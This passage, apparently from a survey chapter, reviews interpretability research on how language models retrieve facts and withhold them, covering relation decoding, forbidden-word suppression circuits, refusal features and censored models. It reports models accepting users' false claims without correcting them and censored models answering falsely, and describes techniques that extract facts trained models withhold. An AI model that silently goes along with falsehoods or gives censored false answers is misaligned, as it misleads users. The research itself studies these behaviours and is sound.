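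The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. It measured only direct contributions to the output, so it could have missed heads that mainly supply information to later layers. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make the two kinds of head less distinct.

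### Reading attributes with a linear map

After enrichment, the subject's vector passes through many more nonlinear layers before the model produces an answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula per relation could replace this part of the computation. Let $s$ be the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $F(s)$ the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Their approximation is

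$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix, $b$ is a fixed vector and $\beta$ is a number that corrects for a tendency to underestimate changes. The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every subject of the relation, from Miles Davis to Cat Stevens for "plays the instrument".

The researchers did not train $W$. They calculated it from the model's derivatives, which describe how a small change in $s$ changes $F(s)$, and averaged the results over eight example subjects:

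$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i} \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i} s_i\right)$$

They then measured how often the formula and the full model gave the same top token for new subjects, a rate they call faithfulness. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. The method did much worse when applied to the subject's initial vector, as we would expect if the early layers have to add the attributes first.

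Other relations did not fit the formula. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried reached more than 6% faithfulness on that relation. The model must retrieve these names in a more complicated way.

Hernandez and colleagues also checked that the model uses the information that $W$ reads. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis instead of "trumpet", they took the final vectors for the two answers, $o'$ and $o$, and calculated the change to the subject's vector that should turn one into the other:

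$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice they used an approximate inverse, because an exact one would amplify noise. For selected relations, adding $\Delta s$ changed the answer about as reliably as replacing the subject's whole vector with another subject's.

The same formula can reveal facts that a model stores but does not output. The researchers wrote prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and had GPT-J complete the same sentence. Across 11,891 prompts, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The formula for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. When the prompt instead told the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%. The false text changed the output but often left the true fact readable at the subject. A failed reading would be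 much weaker evidence that a fact had been removed, because the formula also fails on chief executives whose names the model can output correctly.

Newer models show the same variation between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness of 87.5% for the capitals of countries in OLMo-3-7B, but only 7.5% for people's fathers. To find out why, they built a lens from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled with the subject's name, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Although the lens contained no information about the relation, its rankings correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. A linear map therefore seems to work best when the attribute is already prominent in the subject's vector, as a capital is for a country.

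A relation can also look linear because it has few possible answers. For questions about which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always gave "University" would score 59% without identifying any institution. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they scored, which may have raised the faithfulness figures.

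*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how one vector could hold so many attributes. In its one-layer model, a subject's vector is a sum with one part for each relation. The vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, would contain one part for its state, another for its colour and a third for its opening year. The feed-forward layer selects the part for the requested relation and blocks the others. The researchers proved that with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, vectors whose length grows in proportion to $R \log N$ are enough for perfect recall.

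To check whether training produces such a selector, they froze the feed-forward layer of a trained model and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded an entirely new set of facts. The frozen layer retrieved the new facts correctly, so it could not have been storing the old ones. A key-value memory would have needed new feed-forward weights to store the new facts. With a selector, the facts take up space in the subjects' vectors instead, and the total number of parameters is similar.

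In this small model, damaging the selector would hide an attribute for every subject while leaving all the facts in the vectors. Removing one fact would require changing its subject's vector. Large language models can't work in quite this way, because most names span several tokens and so have no single initial vector. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms could operate in the same model, with the early layers looking up attributes to build the subject's vector and the later layers selecting from it.

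### More than one path through the layers

If enrichment is gradual, we can ask which layers a particular fact needs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) answers this for two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, the study used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single-token answer. It applied two kinds of activation patching, called lock and isolate.

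The lock operation finds the layer by which the model has finished processing the subject. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the experimenter takes the vectors at the name after some layer and reuses them in every higher layer. Later tokens can still attend to these vectors, but higher layers cannot change them. The sufficient layer for that fact is the lowest layer at which the vectors can be locked and the model still answers "German".

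The isolate operation tests whether the model needs every layer up to that point. It requires a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same question about Bill Gates. The experimenter chooses a list of layers. The first receives the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the previous layer on the list. The layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

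To find a short list of layers, Hochman and colleagues start from the initial vectors and repeatedly make the longest jump that keeps the answer correct. In their illustration, the sufficient layer for Merkel is layer 9. Jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 keeps the answer correct. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. They call the resulting list a minimal path, meaning that every layer on it is necessary, although a different path may be shorter.

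They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the sufficient layer, so the path could include deeper parts of the model. This often produced a second, different path to the same answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
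| Mean sufficient layer on the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Path lengths count the initial vectors as a step, and layers are numbered from 0. A Llama path that used every layer up to the sufficient one would therefore have 6.61 steps on average, only 0.7 more than the paths the search found. Two-thirds of the Llama paths skipped no layers. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen's paths much better, since they skipped two layers on average.

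Surprisingly few layers are enough. In GPT-2 XL, the subject's vector kept gaining related words well into the upper layers, but a single attribute can evidently be ready long before this enrichment ends. The number of layers needed also varies widely around the averages, and some facts in both models need 15 or even 20.

Further tests showed that the vector at the sufficient layer is necessary but often not enough. When the researchers replaced it and everything above it with vectors for the wrong person, the correct answer disappeared in more than 99% of cases. When they instead kept the correct vector from the sufficient layer upwards and put the wrong person's vectors in all the layers below, the models still failed to give the correct answer in 44.5% of cases for Llama and 56.1% for Qwen. Information about the wrong person may have reached later tokens and caused some of these failures.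 But supplying the correct vector to every layer, with no wrong person involved, also failed in 37% and 63% of cases respectively. That test has a weakness too, since it gives early layers a kind of vector they would not normally receive.

One reason for the failures is that information about the subject sometimes has to reach later tokens before enrichment is finished. In half of the Llama paths and 64% of the Qwen paths, at least one layer had to pass this information on early. In about 15% of all paths, this was necessary as early as layer 0. The three stages therefore overlap more than in the simple description.

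Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of one path to the end of another. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one such hybrid worked. This shows that a model can reach the same answer through several combinations of layers, and that the steps of one path don't correspond neatly to those of another.

Most facts needed several layers, and for most of them a different set of layers could also produce the answer, so it is unlikely that one layer holds one fact. Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge across many layers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. It might only combine "Angela" with "Merkel", or convert an attribute retrieved by another layer into a form that can be used at later tokens. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge these roles, but the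 isolate operation can't distinguish between them.

The number of alternative paths is probably an underestimate, because the search looked for only two paths per prompt and was greedy: it always took the longest jump available and never went back to try a shorter one. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers an earlier vector from the path instead of vectors from the wrong person, the length of the primary paths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three later in Qwen.

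It is also unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues found them by forcing information through chosen layers, and they suggest that some could be remnants of training that normally do nothing. An unused path could still make a fact harder to remove if it took over after an edit damaged the usual path, as backup attention heads do. The study did not edit any weights, so it does not show how often this would happen.

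## How a model withholds a fact when told not to say it

The simplest way to keep a fact out of a model's answers is to tell the model in the prompt not to state it. This clearly suppresses the fact without removing it, because the model can state it again once the instruction is gone. Researchers can therefore use such prompts to study how a model withholds a fact that it certainly holds.

### The forbidden fact task

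Wang and colleagues studied how Llama-2-chat models handle conflicts between completing a sentence truthfully and obeying an instruction, two aims that usually agree. Each prompt contains a fact to complete and a word the model must not say. In a competing prompt, the forbidden word is the correct answer, so the model has to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without saying "California". In a non-competing prompt, the forbidden word is an incorrect answer, such as "floor", so the model can obey and still answer truthfully. Comparing the two kinds of prompt shows what changes when the instruction forbids the correct answer.

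Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A reduction of that size is enough to suppress many answers, but not those the model gives the highest probabilities. The odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so an answer with a probability of 96.3% has odds of about 26 to 1. Dividing these odds by 1,000 leaves a probability of 2.5%. If the probability starts at 99.99%, the same reduction leaves 91%, and the model will usually still say the forbidden word.

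Wang and colleagues measured such changes in log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Probabilities change little near 0 and 1, even when the odds change a lot. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the odds by about 10,000, which requires a large change in the model's internal scores. Log-odds also let the effects of independent components be added. If two such components each divide the odds by 10, each lowers the log-odds by 2.3, and together they lower the log-odds by 4.6, which divides the odds by 100.

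### Finding the components responsible

Llama-2-7b's prediction depends on a sum of 1,057 contributions at the last token. Anything the model does to suppress an answer must eventually change some of these contributions. To find out which ones, Wang and colleagues used first-order patching, a form of activation patching that replaces one contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

Take L18H9, an attention head in layer 18. The experimenter runs the model on a non-competing prompt and on the matching competing prompt, and saves all the contributions from both runs. The next step is to take the sum from the non-competing run, swap in L18H9's contribution from the competing run, and calculate the probability of the correct answer $a$ again. For any component $i$, this gives

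$$P_i = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(r_i^{\text{comp}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{non}}\right)\right)_a$$

If $P_{\text{non}}$ is the probability before the swap, the component has lowered the log-odds by

$$S_i = \operatorname{logit}(P_{\text{non}}) - \operatorname{logit}(P_i)$$

We can call the average of $S_i$ over many facts the component's suppression score. A score of 2.3 for L18H9 would mean this head alone divides the odds of the correct answer by 10 when the prompt forbids it. A negative score would mean the head makes the forbidden answer more likely.

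The method is "first-order" because it counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum. An early-layer head may matter because it passes information to L18H9, but the method counts that effect in L18H9's score.

Wang and colleagues ranked the components by this measure and found that 35 of them (28 attention heads and 7 feed-forward layers) were enough to produce the full suppression. The 13B and 70B versions needed 36 and 34, although the largest has about five times as many components as the smallest. The abstract of the study's workshop version gives 41 for the 7B model, so the exact count matters little. A software fault had made the token scores from the team's copies of the Llama models differ significantly from the originals, but repeating the experiments with corrected code gave essentially the same results.

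So a few per cent of the components suppress the fact, but none of them turns the suppression on or off by itself. If 35 independent components contributed equally to a thousandfold reduction in the odds of the model stating the fact, each would lower those odds by only about 18%.

### An irrelevant mention of California

To suppress "California", an attention head has to find the word in the instruction and then add something to the last token that lowers the word's score. The ten strongest suppressing heads placed 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the other heads.

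Several of the heads lowered the score of whatever they attended to, which could be a word that nobody had forbidden. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a prompt that forbade an irrelevant word, to which Llama-2-7b-chat correctly answered "California" 96.3% of the time. When they added the words "from California" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, the share of correct answers fell to 17.7%, even though the added words forbade nothing.

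This means the odds fell by a factor of about 120. A passing mention of the word therefore had much of the average effect of an actual prohibition. One copy of the model now produced "San Francisco", previously its second choice, and another produced "Bay". Both answers are associated with the bridge, so the model's output evidently still reflected the subject of the sentence.

The heads may have learned that an answer already named in the instructions is often one to avoid. That rule works on most forbidden fact prompts, where the only reason to mention California is to forbid it. It fails when the word appears for another reason. High accuracy on the task is therefore poor evidence that the heads process the word "not".

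Similar prompts caused the failure in the 7B and 13B models, but some did so only sometimes, and the outcome could differ between two installations of the same model. The team found no such prompt for two versions of ChatGPT or for the 70B model, though it had not searched hard for one that worked on the 70B model.

### Whether the behaviour has a simple explanation

Wang and colleagues hoped to explain the whole suppression mechanism but gave up. They set aside the seven feed-forward layers because few methods existed for analysing them, and the 28 heads differed in what they attended to and what they did with it. They suggested that the behaviour might be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose behaviour can be predicted only by running them. A faithful account of word suppression in Llama-2 would have to explain every quirk like the one about California, so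 perhaps no simple account exists.

Andy Arditi, replying to the study online, drew the opposite conclusion from the same failure. The team had examined what the heads attend to, used this to design a prompt, and correctly predicted that it would mislead the model. In his view, researchers who can make such a prediction have begun to understand the mechanism, even if the heuristic they discovered is faulty.

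Wang answered that this depends on what we mean by understanding. If it means predicting some non-trivial aspects of behaviour, Arditi was right. A stricter standard requires a description that always predicts the model's most likely next word and fits in a 100-page paper. Wang did not believe the rule would fit in 100 pages, because the California failure occurs on some prompts but not others. He also corrected a statement Arditi had quoted from the paper, that the heads attend to correct answers more than to any other word. The team had searched the vocabulary for the words the heads attended to most and built its prompts from those.

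Arditi's argument is more convincing. An exception shows that a description is incomplete, but a better description may still exist. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that proving no short description exists is practically impossible, and they present irreducibility as a conjecture. Wang's stricter standard still matters for removal, because an explanation that is right about most prompts but misses the exceptions can't guarantee that a model will never reveal a fact.

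### Copy suppression

Researchers have a much more complete explanation of L10H7, an attention head in the older model GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that this head lowers the score of particular words, behaviour that resembles the California failure. Earlier researchers had found such heads in narrow tasks, where they seemed to work against the correct answer.

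The head's main function has three steps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, copying it from the text. L10H7 then attends back to "love" because the model is about to predict it. Finally, the head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token put it among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For 95.7%, predicting the token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. They then disabled everything that the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals:

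$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text, so copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does. The remaining quarter is unexplained, as is how strongly the head acts in a given context.

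A forbidden fact prompt meets both conditions for copy suppression, because "California" appears in the text and the model is about to predict it. The prompt containing "from California" also meets them, which would explain why an innocent mention has so strong an effect, but this connection is only a hypothesis. McDougall and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models, but did not examine Llama-2. Copy suppression also cannot fully explain how a chat model withholds a fact, because the model has to obey some instructions about a word and ignore other mentions of it.

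Copy suppression is also relevant to a stranger finding. Besides the 35 suppressing components, Wang and colleagues found others that consistently raised the score of the forbidden word when the prompt forbade it. They called these Waluigi components, after the idea that training a model to have some property makes it easier to bring out the opposite. These components may be adjusting the model's confidence rather than resisting the instruction, as the name suggests. If one of them raised the probability of "California" from 0.001% to 0.1%, the effect would be large in log-odds, a hundredfold increase, but the model would still almost never say the word.

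L10H7 gives this reading some support. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so a head that seems to oppose the right answer in one task can improve the model's predictions overall. But McDougall and colleagues give calibration as one of three possible reasons such heads form. The heads may instead form to correct earlier layers that copy words too readily, or to counteract a tendency to repeat the current word in models that use the same matrix for reading and writing tokens. Nobody has tested which explanation, if any, fits the promoting components in Llama-2.

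### Whether the model still retrieves the fact

The instruction does not change the weights, so a model that obeys it still stores the fact, but it may not retrieve the fact in that run. Because the instruction comes before the question, it could in principle stop the early layers from adding "California" to the vector at "Bridge". Alternatively, the model could retrieve the answer as usual and lower the answer's score at the end.

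The results from Llama-2 fit the second possibility but don't establish it. Changing 35 contributions was enough to suppress the answer, even with all the others kept as they were in a run that produced "California". Some of the 35 could still come from heads that normally extract the answer and stop when the prompt forbids it. First-order patching would give those heads a positive score too.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, followed the answer through the layers of a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A fifth of the 2,500 prompts asked for facts, and the rest asked for things like the last word of an idiom. Rana first measured the probability of the expected answer, then forbade that word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The model said the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

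The logit lens showed almost no sign of the answer up to layer 21 of 28 (counting from 0), with or without the prohibition. The answer's probability then rose in the last six layers, but when the model obeyed, it peaked around layer 25 and fell. For answers that had started at 80% or more, the final probability was 22% when the model obeyed, compared with 93% for the same prompts without the prohibition. When the model disobeyed, the final probability was 86%.

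Even when the model obeyed, the feed-forward part of the last layer added 9.7 to the forbidden word's score, while attention subtracted 1.2. When the model failed, the feed-forward part added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8. Rana measured each component's whole contribution, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how the contribution changes when the prompt forbids the answer. If a feed-forward layer still raises the score of "California", but by less than before, it promotes the word by Rana's measure and suppresses it by Wang's.

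Activation patching shows that when the model obeys, most of the suppression happens in the last two layers, after the answer has become readable. Rana took runs in which the model obeyed and replaced the vector at the last token with the corresponding vector from a run without the prohibition. Replacing it at any layer up to 25 raised the probability of the forbidden answer by at most 7 percentage points. The last two layers could still access the instruction through other tokens and apparently suppressed the answer again. Replacing the vector after layer 26 raised the probability by 24 points, and after layer 27 by 38. The last figure necessarily equals the full effect of the prohibition, because the vector after the final layer determines the output.

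This is the best evidence from forbidden words that the model still retrieves the fact, but the prompt itself contains the forbidden word, so some of what the lens detects may come from the instruction. Rana found that forbidding a word made it more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. To measure the instruction's effect, an experimenter could forbid "California" in a question about a landmark in another state and see how far the word rises. Rana did not make this comparison and tested only one model.

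The same difficulty limits what we can learn from *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026). The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe something without mentioning a related concept, such as an arctic environment without a white bear, and trained probes to detect 17 such concepts in the model's internal vectors. The model never used the forbidden terms, but the probes could still detect the concepts. With vectors averaged over all tokens, the probe's score at layer 1 was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.76 when it asked for the concept, and 0.16 when it didn't mention it.

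At layer 1 the model has hardly begun to process the text, so the probe is probably detecting the words "white bear" in the instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati also forbade concepts by description, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probe could still detect these concepts without the name, but the description supplies most of the concept. At the last token, where the model makes its prediction, the effect of naming a forbidden concept peaked at layer 3 and then faded. The study concerns concepts, not facts, and Ramnauth and Scassellati describe the evidence as correlational.

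A cleaner test would look for an answer that the prompt never mentions. In the experiment with GPT-J and false capitals, the true capital was often readable although it appeared nowhere in the prompt, so it must have come from the weights. Giving a model a false sentence differs from telling it not to state a fact, but the experiment shows that a model can retrieve a fact while outputting something else.

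### When a task suppresses a correction

A model can withhold a fact even when no instruction mentions it. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One asks for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. Given this request alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When the researchers added that the user was writing a literature review, required formal prose and told the model to keep to what the user had outlined, it described the 2008 launch as if it had happened.

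All eight models in the study behaved this way to some extent. Of the claims that it corrected in isolation, each model accepted between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) within a task. These rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim and counted the correction as suppressed if the model fully accepted the claim in any of them. In a separate test of what each part of the task contributes, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the claims when all the parts were present, compared with 90% on the main measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%, compared with 31%.

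That test also showed that the user's supposed occupation and purpose hardly mattered. Asking the model to add no commentary raised full acceptance by 10 percentage points on average across six models, and a length limit raised it by 9. Much of the effect therefore comes from requests that discourage a correction or leave no room for one. These requests are similar to forbidding a word, except that they do not mention the fact at issue. A user who asks for a short answer has no reason to suspect that the model will leave out a correction to keep it short.

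Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the error but doesn't correct it. They examined 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in isolation but accepted within a task. At the tokens of the false claim, the model's internal vectors were almost identical in both cases, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The tokens' surprisal, a measure of how improbable they were under the model, was also strongly correlated between the two conditions (0.96).

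These similarities are weaker evidence than they appear. In the study's examples, the instructions to keep to the task come after the claim. A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the vectors at the claim could not have reflected those instructions, whatever the model later did with the error. Matching levels of surprise also don't show that the model recognized the claim as false, which would require the false date to be more surprising to the model than the true one.

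Chen and colleagues found better evidence by intervening on the model. They calculated the average difference between the last token's vector when the model corrected a claim and when it complied. Adding this direction at a middle layer made Qwen3.5-9B correct 58% of the claims it had previously accepted. In a smaller comparison, the learned direction restored corrections for 50% of claims and a random direction for 10%. The researchers used the same vector for every claim, so it could not have contained the launch date of a particular car. When the model gave the right date, that date must have come from its weights.

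But the study also counted a response as a correction if the model refused or said it could not verify the claim. A direction that made the model more doubtful in general could therefore raise the score without helping the model recall any fact. The intervention had broad effects, lowering accuracy on a subset of the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro from 78% to 61%. The experiment shows that the task had not destroyed the model's ability to object, but it remains unknown how often the model had already retrieved the true fact before complying.

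## How training makes a model withhold facts it holds

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues the text it receives. Chat training then turns the base model into a chat model, which answers some questions and declines others. Behavior learned in chat training applies to every conversation, whereas an instruction in a prompt suppresses a fact only while the instruction is present. Chat training also changes the weights, so a fact that the chat model no longer states might have been erased rather than suppressed.

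Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such changes in Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each one true or false. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the true statement into the false one, to map the layers and tokens where this moved the answer towards "TRUE". The maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. These correlations may overstate the match, because they set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps.

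Vectors copied from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but vectors copied from the chat model into the base model often failed. The chat model had therefore developed new ways of representing the facts and could still use the old ones. Chat training would not be expected to suppress these particular facts, so the experiment shows only that such training can leave recall intact. If a chat model does withhold a fact, the cause may be outside the place where the fact is stored.

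### Features for known and unknown names

One possible cause is a signal that tells the rest of the model whether it knows the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

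$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $a_j(x)$ measures how active it is. Most features are inactive for any given vector, which makes it easier to work out what the active ones respond to.

The researchers asked Gemma for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then scored each feature by

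$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names in each class for which the feature was active at the name's last token. A feature that was active for every known name and no unknown one would score 1. To find features that worked for all four types of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types. The best ones were in the middle layers. The top feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top feature for unknown names on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

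These features come from the base model, since the autoencoders were trained on it, but they also affect when the chat model refuses to answer. Chat training therefore seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction to its internal vectors, it refused almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no component could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "unknown" direction also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the "known" direction made it invent details about a player who does not exist.

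The added directions were about twice as long as the vectors they were added to, so their effects show what the features can do but not how strongly they normally act. The test that altered the weights is better evidence of how the features normally act because it added no directions. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect recall. In Gemma, as in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention heads in later layers copy attributes from the end of a name to the last token of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" feature increased it. A fact could therefore remain in the weights, and even reach the subject's vector, without reaching the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

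This would differ from the suppression Rana found with forbidden words, where the answer became readable at the last token before the final layers suppressed it. If the attribute heads never move the fact to the last token, a lens applied there should show little sign of it, and the fact could easily appear to have been removed.

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for a second kind of feature, one that could separate correct answers from wrong ones when the chat model did not refuse. The best feature in Gemma 2B separated them with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It helped predict whether the model would be right, but was far from enough to show which facts the model held.

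### Refusal as a default

Anthropic found a related mechanism in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal steps by which the model produces its answers. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude declines to speculate by default and answers a question only when features for known entities inhibit this default.

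This circuit may also explain how a model makes things up. If the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, that recognition could switch off the default refusal, and the model would then guess. Lindsey and colleagues connect misfires of this circuit with hallucinations. In the opposite error, the model would withhold a fact it holds because it recognises the name too weakly to switch off the refusal.

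An example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, shows that an active "I don't know" feature is poor evidence that a model lacks an answer. When asked about the square root of 27, a model playing a preschool student replied that it sounded like a maths problem for grown-ups. Without that role, it correctly simplified the root to $3\sqrt{3}$. The role had increased the activity of "I don't know" features. This differs from cases where training makes a model withhold a stored fact, because here the prompt caused the refusal and the model has to work out the answer instead of recalling it.

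Chat models also refuse some requests because the requests are harmful. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors controls whether it refuses them. The same direction is used for many different requests, so it can't hold the answers to them, and a refusal of this kind doesn't show whether the model has the answer.

The two kinds of refusal seem to develop differently. Features for known and unknown names exist before chat training, but Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude forms a general feature for harmful requests during fine-tuning. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction differed between base and chat models, while the direction separating true statements from false ones was much the same in both.

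### Censored models as a test case

Most of these experiments made models refuse by altering their internal vectors. Researchers have also studied political censorship, where developers trained models to withhold facts. Open models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely, but they sometimes answer the same questions correctly.

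For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 test questions on 12 such subjects. To decide what a full answer should contain, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, split the answers into separate facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. This gave them more than 1,500 reference facts. They then sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

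The researchers repeated this with techniques that changed the prompt or how the model generates text, adjusted its internal vectors, or trained it further on unrelated subjects. The table compares ordinary questioning with the technique that recovered the most facts from each model.

| Share of reference facts | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by ordinary questions | 68.8% | 26.5% |
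| Recovered by the best technique | 85.9% | 73.2% |
| Mostly contradicted under ordinary questions | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| Mostly contradicted under the best technique | 8.3% | 20.2% |

GPT-4.1-mini itself recovered 97.8% on the same test. None of the techniques used data about the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the models these facts. Some worked even with material unrelated to honesty, which suggests that they disrupted a tendency to withhold facts more than they encouraged truthfulness.

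Much larger models gave similar results. Techniques that need no access to the weights raised the share of recovered facts from 26.1% to 92.0% in DeepSeek-R1-0528, and from 39.5% to 80.5% in Qwen3.5-397B. No technique eliminated false answers in any of the models.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the two smaller Qwen models to judge their own earlier answers, presented as if another model had written them. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on untruthful and truthful answers, was 86.3%. The smaller model scored 83.2%, but only because it caught nearly all its untruthful answers, and it wrongly flagged 29% of its truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% and 96.3% when it judged the two models' answers.

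A model that can spot its own false answers probably holds some information about the subject, but not necessarily the missing fact. It might flag an answer that sounds like official propaganda, or hold the information that a claim is false without holding the correct answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, its balanced accuracy fell to 34.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

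### Signs in reasoning, wording and language

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also look there for withheld facts. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve requests produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 topics, about 11%, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the final answer. This never happened with the 20 neutral topics used for comparison.

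The pattern shows that the model mentioned the subject in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. It is weaker evidence that the model withheld facts, because the words the researchers counted came from the prompt, and a model can repeat the name of an event in its reasoning without having stored any facts about it. The researchers also used DeepSeek's online service, where filters outside the model could have altered some replies.

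Researchers gave R1's reasoning to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to see what answer it should have led to, then compared the two models' answers. R1's answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective". But the two models might write differently even without censorship, so not every difference can be counted as suppression.

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, measured preferences directly instead of waiting for a model to answer. The study used 31 facts about politically sensitive subjects, each with a true statement and several false alternatives. The margin for each fact is

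$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{true}) - \max_i \log P(\text{false}_i)$$

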